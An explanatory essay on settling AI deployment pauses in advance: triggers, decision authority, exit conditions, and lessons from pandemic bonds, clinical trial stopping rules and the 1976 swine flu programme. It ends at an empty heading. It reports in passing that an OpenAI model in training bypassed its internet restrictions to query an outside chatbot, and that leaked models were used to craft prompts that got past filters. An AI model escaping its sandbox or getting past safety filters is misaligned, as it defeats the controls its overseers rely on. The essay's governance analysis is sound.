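# Deciding in advance when, by whom and for what purpose an AI deployment is paused or restricted

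## What does it mean to settle an AI pause in advance?

A company may discover that an AI model it has released does something dangerous. Someone then has to decide within hours whether to withdraw it from users. Settling a pause in advance means deciding beforehand what would trigger it, who may order it, and what it is meant to achieve. AI developers began publishing such plans in 2023, mainly for their most capable models, and lawmakers have since started to require them.

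*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical pause. A company has sold access to a strong model for six months, and its filters have prevented misuse. Then another firm's model leaks, and people use it to write prompts that get past the filters faster than the company can patch the filters. The company's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The security team calls an emergency meeting, and the company considers keeping access open to approved customers. But attackers with the leaked model could break into those accounts, so the company cuts off everyone. It restores service after training new detection systems against the leaked model and testing that the problem is gone.

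Deciding in advance when, by whom and for what purpose an AI deployment is paused saves time that the company does not have when it needs to act. It also means the decision is made when the people who gain revenue or a lead over competitors from continuing are pressing less hard. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading at a level they set in advance, a rule that *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes as "written when everyone was calm".

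### The parts of a plan

A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a decision or an action. Some companies promise to pause without specifying a trigger. Nvidia's *safety framework* (a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models) refers to mechanisms to "pause development when necessary". The reviewers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asked for more detail on the pause process and on precisely what would trigger it. A company can hardly break a promise worded like Nvidia's, because it decides each time what "necessary" means. Even a precise trigger can fire when there is no real danger (a *false alarm*) or fail to fire when there is one (a *missed alarm*).

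*Decision authority* is the power of a named person or body to order a pause or restriction, as distinct from the power to advise one. If nobody holds it, people can keep warning each other indefinitely while the system runs. Giving it to everybody does not solve the problem either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, his shirt tightening round his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed a marked stop button that any of them was free to press but none was responsible for pressing. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. A plan should also specify who can order an *override*, a decision by a higher authority to set aside a pause or a recommendation to pause. Otherwise the person named to order a pause may find out during the emergency that their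 power was only advisory.

The *action* is the pause or restriction itself, and the company must be able to carry it out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and they found no stop in roughly eighty per cent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and autonomous AI agents. The percentages are probably rough because models did the coding, but the split suggests that the authority to stop a system and the technical means to do so need to be prepared separately.

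The *stated goal* is what the pause is meant to achieve, written so that others can tell whether the company has achieved it. The *exit condition* is what must be true before the pause or restriction ends. In the Anthropic case, the government pointed to a demonstrated way round the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders had little basis for judging the suspension. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier (a model that screens requests) to block that bypass. Written rules rarely cover how a pause ends. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume. Without an exit condition, a pause can continue after the danger has gone, or end because somebody senior has lost patience.

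The last thing to settle is the *default action*, which is what happens if nobody decides within the time allowed. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before a rocket launch, every station must answer in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the ground. A released AI model, by contrast, keeps running if nobody decides, unless the plan says otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to set a chain of command for hours when senior people are unavailable, and to let software act alone where a human would be too slow. For example, a filter should block the design of a new pathogen automatically, since nobody can recall the text after a user has read it. They also recommend a manual route for dangers that no threshold covers.

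### What exactly stops

A *pause* is a temporary stop to an AI system's release, use or training, with the intention of deciding later whether to resume. A *restriction* is a limit short of a stop. Returning to an earlier version is a restriction, because customers still have a working service, though a weaker one. A withdrawal takes a model off the market altogether. It is a pause if the company intends to reconsider, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and otherwise it is the end of the product. In each case, the company also has to decide what the measure covers.

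| What the company stops | What that involves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Taking the model away from all outside users, or holding back a launch | Staff may still run it |
| One feature | Filtering some outputs, or removing web browsing or customers' ability to retrain the model | The rest of the service |
| Access for some users | Blocking known abusers, or admitting only approved customers | Service for everyone else on the right side of the list |
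| Internal use | Ending use by staff and by the company's own AI agents | The stored model still exists, and thieves could take it |
| Training | Halting work that would make a model more capable | Models already in use |

These stops protect against different things. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 restricts deployment if it cannot make a model safe enough for users, and it pauses further development if it cannot protect the model from theft. The reasoning is that the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are worth stealing whether or not the company has released anything. A company that withdraws a model from the public but keeps using it internally has dealt with misuse by customers but has not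 reduced the risk of theft.

Smaller measures are easier to order, because a full shutdown hurts people who did nothing wrong. It can break products that customers have built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. In another of their hypothetical cases, outsiders use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back an hourly cap on prompts, exempts customers such as emergency services, and lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding tracking. Real shutdowns have been quick when little depended on the system. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica within three days.

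All of this assumes that the company still controls access to the model. Once it has published the weights, anybody can run a copy, and most of these measures become unenforceable. Even where companies keep control, their procedures are patchy. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that a provider should document: slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring a model version with notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Its survey found four vendors with partial versions of these. Much of what these vendors document is scheduled retirement, which gives customers time to move but is of little use when a decision has to be made within hours.

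### Karnofsky's example

Many advance promises about AI are *if-then commitments* to apply stated safeguards or stop if an AI system shows a given capability or risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an extended example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Karnofsky chose the danger of a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so multiply the number of people able to build one. The "if" is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a safety framework requires more safeguards. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. A model reaches his tripwire when its coaching can give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He has in mind a college graduate without deep expertise who has perhaps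 $50,000 and six months.

Nobody can run the direct test, in which novices try to build the real weapon with and without the model's help. Karnofsky lists substitutes, from the most informative to the most practical. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless substance. A human expert could stand in for the model over a chat channel, which would show where novices get stuck and give testers material for quick automated questions. The easiest tests to run, and the most common when he wrote, quiz the model on chemistry and biology. Answering such questions is easier than coaching someone through building a weapon, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score doesn't show that the model could do the coaching. Companies can allow for this by acting when a model seems close to the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

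The "then" requires two safeguards. The company may release such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice out of it, and may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A team of testers, perhaps from outside the company, tries to break the first safeguard and certifies it only if they fail. If the company cannot put both safeguards in place, it must not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, once warning signs appear.

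The example has a trigger, an action, a goal and an exit condition, but it lacks a decider. Karnofsky has "a company or regulator" adopt the rule, and for enforcement he mentions policies that keep the board informed and plans for outside audits. He does not say who declares that a model has crossed the tripwire when the tests disagree, or who then orders the stop. This omission is serious because he thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out fully that a given model has a tripwire capability.

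He also accepts that early commitments may contain an "escape clause", which would free a company from its promise if a rival outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. Somebody would also have to judge when a rival was that close. Speaking as METR's policy director, Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, listed a company's obligations in that situation among the unresolved questions.

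Karnofsky's trigger is an ability that testers find in a model, often before release. For a model already released, O'Brien and colleagues propose using events as triggers, such as clear evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous version until it had fixed the fault. O'Brien and colleagues tell companies to define decision authority explicitly, but do not cover how to divide it.

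### From company policies to law

According to Painter, METR formulated the original request to companies in early 2023. Anthropic published the first policy that September, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own in December. Google DeepMind had joined them by the time Karnofsky wrote. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain what it would do on reaching them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

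By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since replaced the version METR counted with one in which it promises less.

The fullest recent survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It treats if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks and contains some evidence that the conditions work as triggers. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model over a threshold. They responded with stronger safeguards as a precaution. These episodes tested whether companies would add safeguards, which let them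 carry on, but not whether they would stop.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence that the frameworks reduce risk as uncertain. The frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, and no standard external audit exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Schuett's warning that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

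Some voluntary practices are now legally required. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so much of what the law demands of a company depends on what that company writes. The European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and more than two dozen companies had signed the accompanying code of practice by December 2025. South Korea has passed its own act, with requirements for "high-impact" systems. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess what these laws change.

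## What makes a good trigger?

AI developers have only a few years' experience of writing triggers. People working in epidemic finance have somewhat more, because several funds have promised since the late 2010s to release money once an outbreak meets preset conditions. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan found no established standard for designing these triggers and proposed their own framework.

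They argue that triggers speed up decisions and protect them from pressure once a crisis begins. The same reasons support settling an AI pause in advance. They apply the argument to closing schools and restricting travel, but do not recommend triggers for every decision.

### Five criteria from epidemic finance

Madhav and colleagues argue that a trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed beforehand. If a trigger is simple, the people who depend on it can tell roughly when it will fire. If a complicated one doesn't fire in a crisis, they may suspect that somebody made it complicated to avoid paying. Transparency means that everyone involved can see the data and the calculation. An objective trigger is based on reliable, consistent measurements, and a verifiable one lets an outsider confirm the result independently. Agreeing on all this beforehand prevents arguments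 while an outbreak spreads.

The designers first need an *event definition*, which specifies what the trigger is for. Health authorities declare an Ebola outbreak after a single laboratory-confirmed case, and they typically declare it over after 42 days without a new linked case. A definition should also list exclusions and specify what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurance disputes went to court over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one attack or two, because large payments depended on the answer. An epidemic fund could face a similar dispute over whether a new variant of a virus is a new outbreak.

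A *quantitative* trigger fires when measured figures, such as confirmed deaths, reach a set level. It can release money within days or weeks, whereas an insurer that waits for proof of loss may take months or years. But the figures are often least reliable where people most need the money, because poor countries may lack the laboratories to confirm cases. The government that reports the cases may also receive the payment.

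A *qualitative* trigger relies on somebody's judgement, often a declaration by the World Health Organization (WHO) of a "public health emergency of international concern". Such a trigger can cover a disease nobody foresaw, but it is hard to predict. Madhav and colleagues point to research showing that WHO's emergency committees applied their criteria inconsistently. They also warn that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency if they know that doing so releases money.

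A qualitative trigger can also leave most of the decision unmade. Under The Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), a WHO declaration is the main trigger for emergency money to low- and middle-income countries, but it only starts a discussion. The fund's staff have three weeks to arrange a board meeting, where the board decides whether to act. If the board cannot agree, it may meet again. The procedures contain no default action, so the fund does nothing if the board keeps disagreeing.

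Money to fight an outbreak does the most good while the outbreak is small, but case counts are still incomplete then and forecasts are poor. Madhav and colleagues suggest basing early triggers on a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a virus is spreading steadily from person to person. Later triggers can use more reliable figures, but by then it may be too late to contain the disease.

Designers also tend to write a trigger for the crisis they have just been through. Madhav and colleagues recommend testing a draft trigger against past outbreaks and a wide range of invented ones, including some that should not set it off, and revising it until it works as everyone expects.

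### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was the first insurance of this kind for governments. The bank created it after donors responded slowly to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Investors and insurance companies agreed to pay up to $425 million to the world's poorest countries if one of the listed viruses met the conditions, and donors paid the premiums. For a coronavirus, according to World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), all of these had to hold together:

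- At least twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- The rolling total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries belonging to the bank's two main lending arms.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 per cent of all cases.
- Cases in the lending arms' member countries were growing exponentially, according to an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

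COVID-19 met these conditions one at a time. China passed 20 deaths on 23 January 2020, and Iran became the second country to reach that number on 27 February, according to *Why aren’t the World Bank’s pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?*, an article on the news site Freethink. The twelve-week wait would have blocked payment until late March in any case. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March. AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data and a few more days to calculate this, and it announced on 17 April that the trigger had fired.

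That was eleven weeks after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Madhav and colleagues count five weeks because they date the declaration to 11 March, when WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The facility then paid 64 countries a total of $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. All of the money had arrived by 30 September.

Critics said the payment was too small and came too late. In *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020), the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank, described the facility as slow and late. According to the World Bank, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases when the trigger fired, only 0.62 per cent of the world total, so by that measure the money came early in their outbreaks. But countries with few tests report few cases, and the true number was probably much higher. No existing fund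 could have covered the cost of the pandemic, so Madhav and colleagues think it is fairer to judge the size of the payment by whether it added to the money already available.

The facility had already attracted criticism over Ebola. Devex, a news outlet that covers development aid, reported complaints that the insurance paid only if a disease crossed a border and killed at least 20 people in each of two countries. The epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020 stayed almost entirely inside that country, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate cash fund, which gave donors more discretion, sent $50 million in 2019.

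Judging the facility by the five criteria, Madhav and colleagues criticize it mainly for being complicated, opaque and hard to verify. The growth condition was the worst in these respects, because outsiders could not easily get the method and data to repeat the calculation. Madhav and colleagues suspect this condition was a concession to investors who wanted proof that an outbreak was still getting worse before they lost their money. However, they defend the thresholds in the Congolese case. The facility's designers had always intended it for epidemics in several countries, so the argument should have been about the event definition.

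The designers covered viruses that had never caused a large emergency. But they wrote the Ebola cover for an epidemic like the West African one, and the next big Ebola epidemic followed a different pattern. They also joined conditions with "and". Each extra condition makes a false alarm less likely but a late or missed alarm more likely. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it ran out in July 2020.

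### Capability thresholds

AI companies' frameworks typically rely on capability thresholds like the tripwire in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sets three tiers for each of several dangers. For chemical and biological weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine. A Tier 2 model gives people with basic training "meaningful" help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 gave. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human involvement by using laboratory equipment. For cyberattacks, Tier 3 includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help.

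These descriptions are fairly simple, and the 2021 baseline is useful because every new model might look like a small step if OpenAI compared it with the latest rival tools. The tiers do less well on objectivity. OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningful", and some of its tests, like the quizzes that Karnofsky describes, can help show that a model is below a tier but cannot prove that it has reached one. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence from expert testers and makes a "holistic judgment", which outsiders cannot easily check.

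OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence, so an inconclusive test is enough to set off the trigger. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, that in December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model "may meet" the higher Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

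The practice is sensible but loosely defined. OpenAI says it has done this but doesn't promise to do it every time. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, so the company has to decide how much doubt is enough, and OpenAI gives no standard for that. Even when a model crosses a tier, OpenAI holds it back only if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an "acceptable" level, for which it gives no figure.

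*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found related problems in Anthropic's first framework. The framework gave little justification for its numerical thresholds and had no mechanism to hold the company accountable if it rated a dangerous model as safe. The paper also identified a gap in how the framework defined the event that triggers action. A company rates one model at a time, but several models together, or one model inside a larger system, could cause a catastrophe that no single rating would predict.

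### How companies word their promises to pause

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends setting thresholds in pairs, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. In an invented example, if a model can answer 80 per cent of a set of expert questions about growing viruses, the filters must block 99.9 per cent of attempts to extract the answers. This makes the trigger precise, since the deployment is paused when the model has reached the first figure and the filters have not reached the second.

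The reviewers scored twelve companies' frameworks on this and other good practice, using 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each framework on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

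The assessment covers promises to pause development under risk analysis and evaluation. The median score in that part was 17 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice would score only 39 per cent, the lowest such figure of the four parts. A company that wanted a better trigger would therefore find few good examples among its competitors. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and without that definition it is hard to decide where to set a trigger.

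The reviewers complain that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together. The reviewers accept that companies may have practical reasons for this discretion while the science is uncertain. They also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. A company with a vague policy could still pause at the right moment, but outsiders could not predict that it would.

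Agreeing on a trigger in advance is also less useful if a company can rewrite it as its models get close to it. The reviewers found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. In August 2026, while OpenAI was weighing the evidence on Astra, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. This helps people hold the company to account later, but doesn't ensure they can object before a new rule applies.

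### Incidents and monitoring alerts

An incident trigger fires after a specified event has happened. Outsiders can often verify the event, because a victim, a regulator or a journalist may know about it independently. OpenAI accepts reports from all of these and from its own staff and software. The hard part is defining the event. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework include a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds are objective, but a company that waited for one to be reached before pausing would be too late to prevent the catastrophe. An incident trigger has to fire on a smaller event that tends to come first, such as the evidence of pathogen design that O'Brien and colleagues propose. OpenAI assesses the severity of incidents under an internal plan, and its public framework sets no severity level at which it must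 withdraw a model.

Triggers can also discourage people from looking for problems. Madhav and colleagues note that South Africa suffered for being the first country to detect and report the Omicron variant of COVID-19. A company that has to withdraw a product whenever its staff confirm an incident has a similar reason to investigate less.

A monitoring alert comes from software that monitors a model while it runs. It is fast and applies the same rule every time, though usually only the company can see the rule and the records. Its value depends on the response to it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training bypassed its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the run did not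 stop automatically as expected and continued for about two and a half hours.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central switch for its research jobs, including training and testing. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If Control Room itself fails, every request for output also fails, so output stops by default. Models that customers use run on a separate system, which has its own way to withdraw them.

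### Safety cases

With a threshold, work continues until somebody finds evidence of danger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI instead proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for some time.

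The two approaches differ most when the evidence is weak. If a company's tests are inconclusive, an ordinary threshold is not triggered and training continues, whereas a safety-case rule stops training because the developer has not made its case. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" practice already works like a safety-case rule when judging whether a model has a dangerous ability. A safety case goes further by requiring a developer who cannot argue that a model is unable to do serious harm to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

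OpenAI's guidelines also contain familiar triggers, such as thresholds for how far a model recognises that it is being tested, and an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before it moved to outside users, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

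A safety case does badly on some of the five criteria. It is a long argument, so it is not simple, and somebody has to judge whether it succeeds. If the company that wrote the case also approves it, shifting the burden of proof may have little practical effect. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be far better than existing practice.

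### False alarms and missed alarms

Reversing the burden of proof will stop some work that was safe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to stop safe work compared with letting unsafe work continue. A simple calculation with invented figures can show this.

Suppose a pause costs $1 million, the harm would cost $500 million, and a pause averts half of that harm. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, pausing pays when

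*p* × $250 million > $1 million, or *p* > 0.4%.

Now suppose the company faces 1,000 cases, of which 1 per cent are dangerous. Its test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. On average, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms, about 15 per cent, are real, so most of the pauses are unnecessary. Pausing on every alarm is still worthwhile, because 15 per cent is far above the break-even point of 0.4 per cent. The pauses cost $58.5 million and avert $2.25 billion of harm. When the test gives no alarm, the chance of danger is about 0.1 per cent, which is below the break-even point, so the company should carry on, although it will miss one dangerous case in ten.

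Nobody knows the real share of dangerous cases for AI models, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on the assumed 1 per cent. With the same test and costs, pausing after an alarm is justified unless dangerous cases are rarer than about one in 4,500. This is the best argument for acting when a company cannot rule out a danger. In this example, ruling out the danger well enough could in practice mean showing that its probability is below 0.4 per cent.

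If each pause costs $50 million, the break-even chance of real danger rises to 20 per cent. An alarm with a 15 per cent chance of being real justifies a pause only if the pause costs less than about $38 million. If pauses cost more than that, a company could require a second test before pausing. If that test is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, about 77 per cent of double alarms are real. But requiring both alarms misses nearly two in ten dangerous cases, and the second test takes time. It may be better to let a single alarm trigger a cheap restriction, such as limiting access, and keep the full pause for a confirmed danger. Repeatedly checking the results of a clinical trial creates a related risk of false alarms, which investigators limit with statistical stopping rules.

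People may also start to ignore a trigger that is usually wrong. They may even count successful pauses as false alarms, because when a company pauses and nothing bad happens, it is often unclear whether the pause prevented harm or there was no danger. If each pause again costs $1 million but staff ignore half the alarms at random, the net benefit falls from about $2.2 billion to $1.1 billion. A less sensitive test could then do better. If it catches 70 per cent of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones, about 41 per cent of its alarms are real, and if staff act on all of them, the net benefit is about $1.7 billion. When stops are cheap and easy to reverse, a company can keep the more sensitive test and let software act on every alarm, since the response then doesn't depend on staff believing the alarm is real.

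## What do pauses of vaccines and clinical trials show?

Health authorities have several times stopped using a vaccine after a few dozen or fewer reports of harm among millions of people. An AI company faces a similar decision when it hears of a few serious incidents among its users. Clinical trial researchers face this decision while they are still testing a treatment, and they have the firmest rules for making it.

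### How clinical trials stop early

A *data monitoring committee* is a group of experts, usually independent of the people running a trial, who examine the results while the trial is under way. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial plans, tells researchers to specify before they begin who sits on the committee, how independent it is, what would justify stopping early, and who makes the final decision. In a trial testing whether treating symptomless thrush in pregnancy prevents premature birth, the committee's tasks include checking side effects, evidence of harm and new findings from elsewhere, according to *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*.

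The committee cannot stop the trial the first time the treatment seems to make a difference. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and each extra look at the data raises that risk. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, it rose above 8 per cent with two looks and above 11 per cent with four. The risk would be higher if the looks were independent, at almost 10 per cent with two and about 19 per cent with four, but each look includes the earlier data.

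An *O'Brien-Fleming boundary* corrects for this by demanding much stronger evidence early in the trial. The evidence is measured by *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. A single test at the 5 per cent level requires a *z* of 1.96 in either direction. The formula in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* makes the boundary fall with the square root of the information collected. For *K* equally spaced looks, this means that

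boundary at look *k* = final boundary × √(*K*/*k*).

Statisticians choose the final boundary so that the risk of a false finding over the whole trial stays at 5 per cent. With four looks, the final boundary is about 2.02, which gives the values below. The last column shows the main alternative, a Pocock boundary, which is the same at every look.

| Share of data collected | O'Brien-Fleming *z* | Chance of a *z* this large if there is no difference | Pocock *z* |
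|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.05 | 0.005% | 2.36 |
| 50% | 2.86 | 0.4% | 2.36 |
| 75% | 2.34 | 1.9% | 2.36 |
| 100% | 2.02 | 4.3% | 2.36 |

The O'Brien-Fleming method makes the final test only slightly harder to pass than it would have been without the earlier looks, so a trial needs few extra participants. In the same simulations, one early look increased the maximum number of participants by between 0.4 and 3.8 per cent. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers have to set the boundaries before the trial starts, so that nobody can move them after seeing the results.

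The actual boundary depends on when the looks happen and which version of the method is used. The thrush trial has one early look, at half the data, with a boundary of 2.95. *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, which compares antibiotics with a placebo in premature babies, has its first look after a third of the babies have enrolled. The boundary at that look is 3.66, whichever group is doing worse.

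A trial doesn't usually stop automatically when its results cross a boundary. The committee makes a recommendation, and somebody else decides. In the thrush trial, a steering group decides. *CeRebrUm and CardIac Protection with ALlopurinol in Neonates* reports that the principal investigator decides in a trial of a drug for newborns having heart surgery, so the person who runs the trial can reject independent advice to end it. The researchers in a Kenyan malaria trial may continue even after the results cross a boundary. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent* reports that a committee that advises on such trials strongly recommends against stopping them early for benefit, because they are meant to demonstrate value to public health.

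Boundaries this strict are also poor at catching rare harms. A few babies with an unexpected and serious reaction would not bring *z* anywhere near 3.66. The antibiotics trial's board may therefore also use its judgement to recommend stopping over a safety problem that nobody anticipated. Officials mostly have to rely on this kind of judgement when a vaccine is already in public use.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

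In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. More than 200 were infected, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). In 1976, David Sencer was director of the US Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme there. In March, on Sencer's recommendation, President Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole population. Vaccinations began on 1 October, but the expected pandemic never came.

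Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg published a study of the programme in 1978. Their chapter *Sencer Decides* describes a 10 March meeting of CDC's vaccine advisory committee. Most members seem to have put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but none gave a number at the meeting. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was present recalled that nobody answered.

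Sencer then sent his superiors a memo that treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision, to be made within two weeks. Manufacturing was that urgent because the companies grew the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to produce them. But nobody had to decide in March whether to inject 213 million people in the autumn.

In *Reflections*, their concluding chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to order the vaccine from the decision to inject it. The government could have ordered the vaccine at once and started injections only after an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer's plan also relied on assumptions he had not set out for review, such as that one dose would be enough and that Congress would not have to pass a law on liability. Both proved wrong that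 summer, because children turned out to need two doses and the manufacturers refused to release vaccine without legal protection. Ford still had no basis for reconsidering, because his advisers had told him only that a pandemic was possible, and it remained possible.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have liked the experts to state probabilities, since two people who give different numbers have to explain why. They expected doctors to resist, so they proposed Alexander's question as the next best thing. *Useful Questions*, an appendix to their study, lists many questions for officials facing another flu threat. They recommend asking every group of experts, whatever its field, the last question on the list: what new information would change your recommendation, and how?

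CDC staff had serious reasons not to wait. An injection takes about two weeks to give protection, and in that time flu could spread through a city and reach other cities by air. Some officials also feared being blamed if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Many years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, a leading virologist who advised the government, defended immediate vaccination as based on what science could offer in an unprecedented situation.

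Sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. This was probably optimistic, because the actual campaign reached only about 40 million people in its first ten weeks, after months of preparation. More people would have come forward if the disease had been spreading, but stockpiling would still have been a gamble. Sencer's mistake was to commit the government to vaccinating without saying what would make it switch to stockpiling. Sencer and Millar maintain that overreacting is better when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate".

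### Two pauses in 1976

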